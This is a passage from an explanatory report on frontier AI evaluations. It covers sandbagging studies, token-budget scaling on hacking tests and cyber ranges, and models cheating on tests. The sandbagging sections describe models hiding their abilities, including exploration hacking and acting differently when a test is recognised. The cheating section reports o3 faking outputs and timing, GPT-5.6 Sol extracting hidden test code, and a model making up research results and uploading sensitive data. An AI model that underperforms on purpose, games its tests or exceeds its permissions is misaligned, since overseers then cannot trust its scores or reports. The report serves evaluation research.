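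METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 in which an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the capability and monitoring results were not misleading.

This is better evidence than the score alone, but it depends on the model's reasoning revealing a decision to fail. Separate METR experiments give that assumption some support. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. A complicated plan to underperform would probably leave similar traces, but a simple habit of answering badly might not. The checklist depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge. Later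 in 2025, METR used one with Anthropic to confirm assumptions behind its review, but could not publish the answers at the time.

By June 2026, better behaviour in tests had become ambiguous evidence of safety. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed the model reasoning a great deal about the test environment. METR wrote that much better behaviour from future models might make it more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because they might have learned to evade detection. One advantage of capability tests is that each new frontier model usually outperforms the last, so an unexpected fall in a score would give testers a reason to investigate. However, a model could hide part of its improvement and still score higher than its predecessor.

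### Models trained to hide an ability

To test whether evaluators can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured what each model could do with the password, then tried to reach the same score without it.

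The experiments used models of about seven billion parameters on coding, mathematics, MMLU and explaining errors in code. A further experiment used tiny models trained on an artificial task to see whether hiding an ability from the start made it harder to recover.

| Method or condition | How much of the hidden ability returned |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations with long answers | Often most of it after a single demonstration |
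| Fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers (MMLU) | Most of it after a few hundred |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, many of them wrong | Only part of it, however many demonstrations they used |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers | Often most of it, but little or none if the model's starting answers were too poor |
| Ability hidden from the start of training (artificial task) | As much, but with two to four times the demonstrations |

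Long answers probably worked better because each contains more information. A choice between four options carries at most two bits, whereas a worked solution shows a whole way of answering. On tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four.

Good demonstrations were not always enough. Training on reference answers never brought the models to their full score at explaining errors in code, probably because they could not imitate those answers well. Demonstrations from a single subject or level of difficulty often restored performance in others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject in which the model had never held back was not very effective.

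### The UK institute's sandbagging exercise

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden capabilities. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether a team without such knowledge could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

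In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. It suspected all three benign models and considered only one model, a sandbagger, fit to release.

The blue team misjudged one benign model. The red team had taken a small, weak model and added layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The blue team therefore expected more of it and found its ordinary failures suspicious. Real testers also have to decide how well a new model ought to perform, and if they expect too much, they can mistake real weakness for concealment.

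In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It now classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct demonstration restored the performance of the model that underperformed on many tests, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The other sandbagger underperformed only on hacking tasks, and the team ran out of time to train it on those. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have restored its performance too.

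The same training raised some benign models' scores by ten percentage points or more, so a gain did not prove sandbagging. The size of a gain could also be misleading. One hacking demonstration raised the second sandbagger's score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13.

Two other kinds of training were less reliable. Training the models not to refuse did not improve either sandbagging model's performance, although earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way. Training on different tasks helped with the model that underperformed broadly but not the one that underperformed only on hacking.

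The exercise was harder than most current evaluations in one respect, because the red team could train models specifically to deceive the blue team. But hidden abilities may be easier to draw out of a model trained to unlock them with a password than out of one that holds back based on its own reasoning, which would have made the exercise easier. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any method would succeed, because they had only one blue team and few models.

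### Whether fine-tuning limits what a model can hide

These experiments suggest a way for testers to estimate an upper limit on a model's hidden ability. They fine-tune the model to do its best on tasks like those in the test, then score it on the test. If the model had been holding back, the training would have penalised this and removed the habit. If the score is still low, the model probably cannot do much better in real use, and testers can conclude this without knowing whether it had been sandbagging.

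Such a ceiling covers what the model might do on its own if it stopped holding back, but what users might achieve later with better tools or much more training still needs a safety margin. Outside testers also need permission to fine-tune the model, which the most basic of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels does not include.

The argument assumes that a model that would hold back in the test also holds back in training. The narrow sandbagger in AISI's exercise shows how this assumption can fail, because training on other tasks left its hacking performance unchanged. Suppose testers randomly divide ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for the test. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test half. If it holds back on two, the chance that both are in the test half is 22% (56/252). Random division works well with thousands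 of similar questions but not with a handful of very different tasks.

If a model hides only one ability, the isolated weakness may stand out, and if it hides many, the developer's ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. This makes broad sandbagging on useful skills, such as programming, less plausible. The argument is less reassuring for unusual abilities, because nobody knows what score to expect.

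The training must also penalise holding back, which requires demonstrations or grades good enough to distinguish a model's full ability from a weaker performance. Weak demonstrations teach a model to stop short of its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to bring out Claude 3's abilities in hacking and weapons-related subjects. The problem has grown as models have overtaken specialists, because training on an ordinary expert's answers might now lower a model's score.

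People can compensate by spending a week demonstrating a task that a model does in minutes. But perhaps nobody knows what the best attempt at a long research project looks like. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a demonstration, but testers must still be able to recognise good work.

Even with a good training signal, reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. One of the methods Greenblatt and colleagues used generated 32,000 answers (50 rounds of 640). A model that answered correctly once in 100,000 tries would have only about a 27% chance of producing even one correct answer in that many attempts (1 − 0.99999^32,000). A model that deliberately avoided good answers could block its own training in the same way, which researchers call exploration hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues found that starting with a few demonstrations, even of middling quality,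 often let reinforcement learning reach high scores in fewer steps.

A model might also do well whenever it recognises training and hold back elsewhere. Training would then have nothing to correct, and the model would still score low on the later test. Evaluation awareness matters most to the argument in this case. Taylor and colleagues call for more research into whether models can behave this way.

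Trained-in passwords may not resemble anything a model would develop by itself. Greenblatt and colleagues' models followed a simple rule, and their strong answers may have been unusually easy to recover because the researchers had trained the models to give them. A model with more complicated reasons for holding back might need far more training to stop, but it might be easier to catch if it had to reason in writing about when to fail.

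The ceiling is therefore most credible for short tasks whose answers testers can check, and when they can train the model on very similar tasks. It is much less credible for long research projects and for abilities beyond those of any available expert.

### Detecting or undoing underperformance

Testers have several ways to look for sandbagging in a model's answers or internal activity. Some small models favour certain answer positions when they sandbag. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when instructed to underperform, chose option E or F 58% of the time. Testers can check for this pattern by shuffling the options, but not finding it proves little, because a more capable model might sandbag without it.

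Internal probes did better than transcripts in AISI's exercise. Probes that the blue team had trained to recognise dishonesty gave consistently high readings for the broad sandbagger. They also reacted to harmless habits of speech in a benign model, and the team did not rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later research in which probes worked differently from model to model and did not carry over well between kinds of deception.

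Another method adds random noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement may mean that the noise has disrupted whatever was holding the model back. After AISI's exercise, the best noise setting multiplied scores by 1.09 on average where the sandbaggers were underperforming and by 1.04 where they were not. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. Noise had roughly doubled the scores of models that had only been told to underperform, so success on an easy example is weak evidence that the method will work on harder ones.

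More precise changes to internal activity can restore an ability without further training. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studied three small models and four ways of making them underperform, including prompts and fine-tuning. According to the paper, early layers encode the intention to underperform along a single direction in the model's internal activity, and a later layer uses this signal to select an answer. Replacing the signal between these layers with its value from honest behaviour restored full performance. The method requires an example of the model's internal activity during honest behaviour, which testers may not have if they don't already know when the model is being honest.

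Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers fine-tune models on tasks like those in the test instead of relying on detecting sandbagging. Developers can then base a release decision on the higher score, whether the model was hiding its ability or had merely received poor elicitation. But the cause matters for other decisions, because a developer that finds deliberate sandbagging would also have to question its alignment tests and any safety work the model had done.

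## Compute budgets, late 2025 to mid-2026: a score becomes a curve

A model working at full effort will still fail if testers stop it too early. Agent tests usually end at a limit on tokens, steps, time or money. Until late 2025, the choice of limit rarely changed the result of a hacking test, because models lost track of their work, could not recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. In 2024, the performance of METR's GPT-4 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that frontier models released in November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Researchers call the improvement from larger budgets inference scaling, because it comes from computation the model uses while working (inference) and not from its training.

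The budgets sound enormous partly because a total-token budget counts what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its recent history before each action. With 100,000 tokens of history in view, 500 actions use 50 million tokens. A long attempt also outgrows the model's context window, so the scaffold has to compress the history. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold replaced earlier steps with the model's own summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Without some form of compression, a model may stall for lack of memory, and testers could mistake that for the limit of its ability.

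### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers can use the same token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. If a task takes at least 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 5 million tokens will all fail, while one of 50 million may succeed. If the task depends on having the right idea early, ten short attempts may work better, because a model in a long attempt can persist with a bad plan.

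McFadyen and colleagues, all at AISI, compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They counted a set of ten attempts as a success if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts, same total budget | Total tokens at which ten attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
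| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Fresh starts helped most with questions that a model can answer without tools. On the three benchmarks that require extended work with tools, they helped only when each short attempt had a substantial budget. The scoring also favours short attempts because it assumes that the user can recognise the right answer among the ten. That assumption usually holds for a hacker, but not for a patient with ten medical opinions.

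Newer models gained less from starting over. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long attempt than with many short ones, although McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems. A test with many short attempts is therefore a poorer guide to newer models than it was to older ones. The American institute used such a test in 2024, when it gave o1 ten attempts of up to 100 messages each.

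### The March 2026 study

AISI carried out the March study with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Each ran some of its own private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates rose with budget for all models, but more for the newer ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

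An AISI run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's hacking suite would therefore cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford that, but the total grows quickly for anyone who tests many models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one public comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks at $40,000, although its 21,730 runs averaged less than $2 each.

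AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. To illustrate what this could mean for a safety decision, it described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, which is 4.6 doublings (log₂ 25). The gain of 25 points therefore works out at about 5.4 points per doubling, and the success rate at a budget of B million tokens is:

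success rate (%) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2)

The next doubling, to 100 million tokens, would raise the rate to about 35%. Reaching 50% would take about 2.7 more doublings, to about 650 million tokens.

The same formula gives a rate slightly below zero at 1 million tokens and above 100% after enough doublings, so it can hold only over part of the range. The curve may flatten once the model has solved every task it can. It may also jump if many of the remaining tasks need about the same amount of work and the budget becomes large enough to cover it. Even if the straight line were correct, measurement error would leave the slope uncertain. If each rate came from 100 independent attempts, the slope could plausibly be from 3.2 to 7.5 points per doubling. A test at 100 million tokens would be much better evidence than the formula.

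The illustration also shows why testers need results for individual tasks. The tokens used in one long attempt would be enough for 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success on every task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.95^25), far more often than the long attempt. If the short attempts always solved the same few tasks, repeating them would gain nothing. The larger budget adds to what repetition can achieve only to the extent that it lets the model solve tasks that short attempts cannot.

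Testers can draw such a curve by running the model once with a large budget and noting when it succeeds, or by running it separately at each budget. The results may differ. METR (2026) notes that people and models may choose a different strategy if they know how long they have. A model that expects to use 50 million tokens might spend its first 2 million exploring, while one that knows it has only 2 million might go straight for the most likely answer. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves from long runs, so the curves may understate what a model could do if it planned for a small budget. METR recommends telling models their budget and how testers will score them, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

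### What budgets do to time horizons

In July 2026, AISI examined which tasks a limited token budget puts out of reach. For 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens required rise roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. As a rough guide, AISI suggests thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, though these round numbers rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. The tokens required also vary a great deal between individual tasks.

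A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine a strong model's time horizon. AISI used a demanding version of this measure, which requires an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The budget also affects estimates of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 would take about 13 months, and AISI got the same increase by changing only the budget. For models from the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.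 The same increase in slope would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

AISI had kept the low limit to make old and new models comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that take people at least eight hours. The longest task in the suite at that point took 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI had since added longer tasks. The July analysis used a penalised fit, which can produce a finite estimate even when a model solves nearly every task, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. The evidence that low budgets shorten the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for the 14-hour figure.

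Newer models do not necessarily get more from each token. McFadyen and colleagues found that most progress between models came from solving new tasks and solving the same tasks more reliably, rather than from solving them with fewer tokens. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, similarly reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest useful budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. This is compatible with AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets, because a model that keeps making progress for longer gains more overall even if each token adds no more than before.

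### The cyber ranges

Long attempts matter most on cyber ranges, where a mistake early in an attack can block everything that follows. AISI's range *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. No model AISI had tested by July 2026 completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

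In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was still improving on the range at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected a larger budget to help further. Testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen progress but no completed attack.

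AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished *The Last Ones* in six of ten attempts. A difference between three and six could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 finished the same range in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second range, *Cooling Tower*, which it did in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on that range's ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial equipment. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, having completed most of the steps, while the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after completing few. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model has nearly finished the test or that it cannot go any further.

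These ranges had no active defenders, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. By December, AISI had built harder ranges. The hardest, *Zero Energy*, has stronger security controls and no route deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

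### Cost per success

A larger budget makes each attempt more expensive as well as more likely to succeed. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes combining cost and success rate by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On one challenge, which required exploiting a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. On another, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, so a success cost about $965, which many criminals could afford.

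The measure can also help testers choose a budget. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so the few successes are expensive. Cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A made-up example shows the pattern:

| Token limit | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
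| 2 million | $0.40 | 1% | $40 |
| 10 million | $2 | 10% | $20 |
| 20 million | $4 | 25% | $16 |
| 50 million | $9 | 40% | $22.50 |
| 100 million | $16 | 45% | about $36 |

Raising the token limit lowers the average cost per success as long as each additional success costs less than the average so far. Raising it from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds $2 per attempt and yields 15 more successes per 100 attempts. Each extra success therefore costs about $13, and the average falls. Raising it from 20 million to 50 million adds $5 per attempt for another 15 successes, or about $33 per extra success, so the average rises.

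AISI suggests that the minimum lets evaluators get the most from a test without overspending. It works well for estimating what an attack would cost someone who can keep trying. But in the example, a tester who stopped there would report a 25% success rate for a model that can reach 45%, and an attacker with one valuable target might be willing to pay more for the higher rate.

A real test shows the same difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, on the hacking benchmark Cybench. With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, the model solved 76.1% of the challenges at $1.03 per solution. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86.4% at $1.45. By the same accounting, each additional solution cost about $4.60, which is several times the average but still very little for an attacker.

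If a model never succeeds, cost per success is undefined. Irregular therefore recommends reporting how much testers spent before giving up, including the cost of tools and human help. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is much better evidence of a limit in the model's ability than one that testers abandoned after $2.

Comparing these costs with human wages helps separate two reasons for rising budgets. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models may use more computation because they do longer jobs, or because they use more for a job of the same length. Only the second makes a model more expensive relative to a person. AISI's most expensive attempts at 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so at the same prices a 100-million-token attempt at *The Last Ones* would cost less than $120. With three successes in ten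 attempts, each success would cost less than $400, or less than $20 for each of the expert's 20 hours. Mythos Preview may have cost more per token than the models in the March study, but even at ten times the price it would be competitive with a skilled professional.

### Where a larger budget adds little

On HealthBench, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. A model can't check medical advice or answers to written biology questions this way, so the hacking results are a poor guide to how much a larger budget would help on the biology questions.

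Feedback on whether an answer is right can matter as much as the budget. In some runs, the models could submit several answers and were told whether each was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised their success rate by 25.2 percentage points between the first answer and the last, compared with 9.3 points when they had to judge their own answers. Testers should count the larger gain only if a real user would get the same feedback, as a hacker would.

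The evidence on software is mixed. AISI's July post reports gains of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks, because they started at the top of the range other testers already used, about 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. Most of the improvement came within budgets some testers already allowed. METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget on its software tasks from 8 million to 32 million tokens in one scaffold, and its preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed.

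Time limits can distort a comparison too. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), OpenAI's models scored much higher on Terminal-Bench with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, than with a general one. Most of the difference disappeared when the testers extended the time limits up to 32-fold. The general scaffold had mainly been slower, so someone with a day to spare would have lost little by using it.

Extra tokens also do little for a model that has chosen the wrong approach. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other models by training them further. On an easy mathematics test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder tests, the agents used the remaining tokens to refine their initial strategy rather than to find a better one. Defensive security work showed a similar limit. When Kassianik and colleagues asked DeepSeek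 v4 Flash to investigate records of past attacks, doubling its spending limit raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

A newer model can do worse than its predecessor on some tasks, whatever the budget. AISI found this on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Chance could explain part of this. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt and get five attempts each, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time. But where the decline is real, an attacker can use the older model, so testers who want to know what AI makes possible should keep the best result for each task from any available model.

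### Whose budget to match

The right budget depends on the attacker in the threat model. Irregular describes criminals who attack many systems, can retry at little risk and need only occasional success. Their main obstacle is the cost per success, and $100 or even $1,000 is a small one. A state-backed group attacking one sensitive network can afford a very large budget but may get only a few attempts, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and close the route. The success rate of a single long attempt therefore matters more. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing across the range of budgets. Results at high budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could do, and results at low budgets indicate how widely an ability is available.

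As prices fall, attackers can afford larger token budgets for the same model. Irregular's example is a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 a year later. That tenfold drop would allow about 3.3 more doublings of the token budget for the same money. At 5.4 points per doubling, the model in AISI's illustration would gain about 18 points in a year with no change to the model or its scaffold, if the trend continued that far. A developer that plans to keep a model available for a year should therefore test it at the budget attackers will be able to afford by the end of that year. Irregular recommends reporting token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers can recalculate the cost as prices change.

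No budget can guarantee that a larger one wouldn't raise the score, but testers can check whether the curve is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if the gain over the last doubling corresponds to less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, so their scores were lower bounds, even though that budget was 20 times the one AISI used for its long-term trend. AISI is now trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which a model stops solving new tasks, and to predict results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones.

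In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk, Brown argued that developers should report performance as a curve and update their safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large budgets. Most published results do not yet include enough information for readers to plot such a curve themselves. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, including system cards, papers and leaderboards, 69% stated no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit.

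## Cheating during capability tests, 2025 to 2026

A larger budget gives a model more time to solve a task, but also to find a way around it. Suppose a hacking task requires breaking into a server and reading a hidden string. If the model instead finds the string posted online, automatic scoring will record a success, and the test will overstate the model's hacking ability.

Evaluators differ slightly on which shortcuts count as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts those that fall outside a task's scope or break its rules. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025), say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers built it, even if no written rule forbids this.

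Neither definition requires an intent to deceive. A model might misread a vague rule, or treat a hacking exercise as a game in which unusual methods are part of the challenge. CAISI's *Background* argues that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement. A string copied from a website is no evidence of hacking skill, whatever the model thought the rules were. The model's intent does matter for judging whether people can trust it to do what they ask.

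### The first reports, 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described several cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program instead returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time.

METR found cheating in 0.7% of an early o3's runs on its main collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher, or about 30%, on RE-Bench, the research-engineering benchmark. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated every time. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model can read the whole scoring program, which makes the program easier to exploit and may also give the model the idea of cheating. RE-Bench tasks are also harder and used a different scaffold.

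Misunderstanding explains only some of these cases. On some tasks, o3 reliably described its actions as matching the user's intentions. But when METR asked it about its plan to return the precalculated answer, it answered ten out of ten times that the plan did not match those intentions. The people METR paid to do the same tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

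Other evaluators were finding the same problem. The data company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. CAISI then searched its old test records and, in December 2025, published the share of runs in which a model had succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Minimum share of runs |
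|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

The high rate on CVE-Bench came partly from a few tasks with loopholes that several models had found. Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. CAISI reports that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Failed guesses do not inflate a score, though they use up tokens the model could have used on the task.

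### What a cheating run says about ability

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in four runs, cheating in three and failing in three. Its score is 40% (4/10) if testers count the cheating runs as failures, 57% (4/7) if they drop them, and 70% (7/10) if they count them as successes.

Testers want to know how often the model would have succeeded if the shortcut had not been there. Let q be the share of the three cheating runs in which it would have done so:

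honest success rate = (4 + 3q) / 10

Counting cheats as failures assumes that q is 0, meaning that the model cheated only when it could not have solved the task without cheating. Dropping the runs with cheating assumes that q is 4/7, meaning that the model would have solved the task as often in those runs as it did in the others. Counting cheats as successes assumes that q is 1.

The 40% is a sensible lower bound because it includes only honest successes. But a model may take a shortcut because it is quicker, even when it could have done the task properly, and counting that run as a failure hides a real ability.

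Dropping runs with cheating can cause the opposite error if the model cheats mostly on hard tasks. For example, a model might have 18 honest successes and no cheating in 20 runs on short tasks, but two honest successes, two failures and 16 cheats in 20 runs on long tasks. Its success rate on long tasks is 10% if testers count cheats as failures, 50% if they drop them and 90% if they count them as successes. The 50% is based on only four runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

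These differences become much larger when testers convert scores into a time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the example, counting cheats as successes gives the model 90% on both short and long tasks, so the curve is almost flat and would cross 50% far beyond the longest task, if at all.

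A cheating run can also be evidence of a different ability. A model that breaks into the scoring system during a programming test has not shown that it can write the program, but it has shown some skill at hacking. What counts as a shortcut may also depend on the threat model. An attacker exploiting a known flaw would search for published attack code, so a test that forbids this measures the model's own skill better than it measures the danger. If the test instead represents a break-in that nobody has done before, looking up the answer would be a shortcut, because a real attacker would have no answer to find.

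### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on the scoring rule. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its basic scaffold. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

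| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Only the 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, and the top of its interval is well above it.

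METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the test showed OpenAI's newest model to be unremarkable.

METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is reasonable, since a leap from about 11 hours to 270 would probably have shown up elsewhere. But it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement, because the developer's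 benchmarks can have their own loopholes and the trend may not hold for a new model. The limitation about the trend also applied to METR's judgement of Claude Mythos 5 that month.

The behaviour also occurred outside METR's tasks. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card estimates that in about 0.25% of coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' real work, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI attributed this to the model trying too hard to finish tasks and interpreting instructions too loosely. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, because this suggested it would also notice more serious misbehaviour.

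### The UK institute's study

In July 2026, AISI published a broader study of cheating in its hacking tests. It used an automatic monitor to review 475 runs from each of five models, none of which it had prompted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model made an attempt:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
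|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are attempts, which did not necessarily succeed, and the monitor may have missed some. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

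AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large effect on how often it cheats. If the runs were independent, chance would not easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could explain all the differences between the three OpenAI models. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a modest link between capability and cheating.

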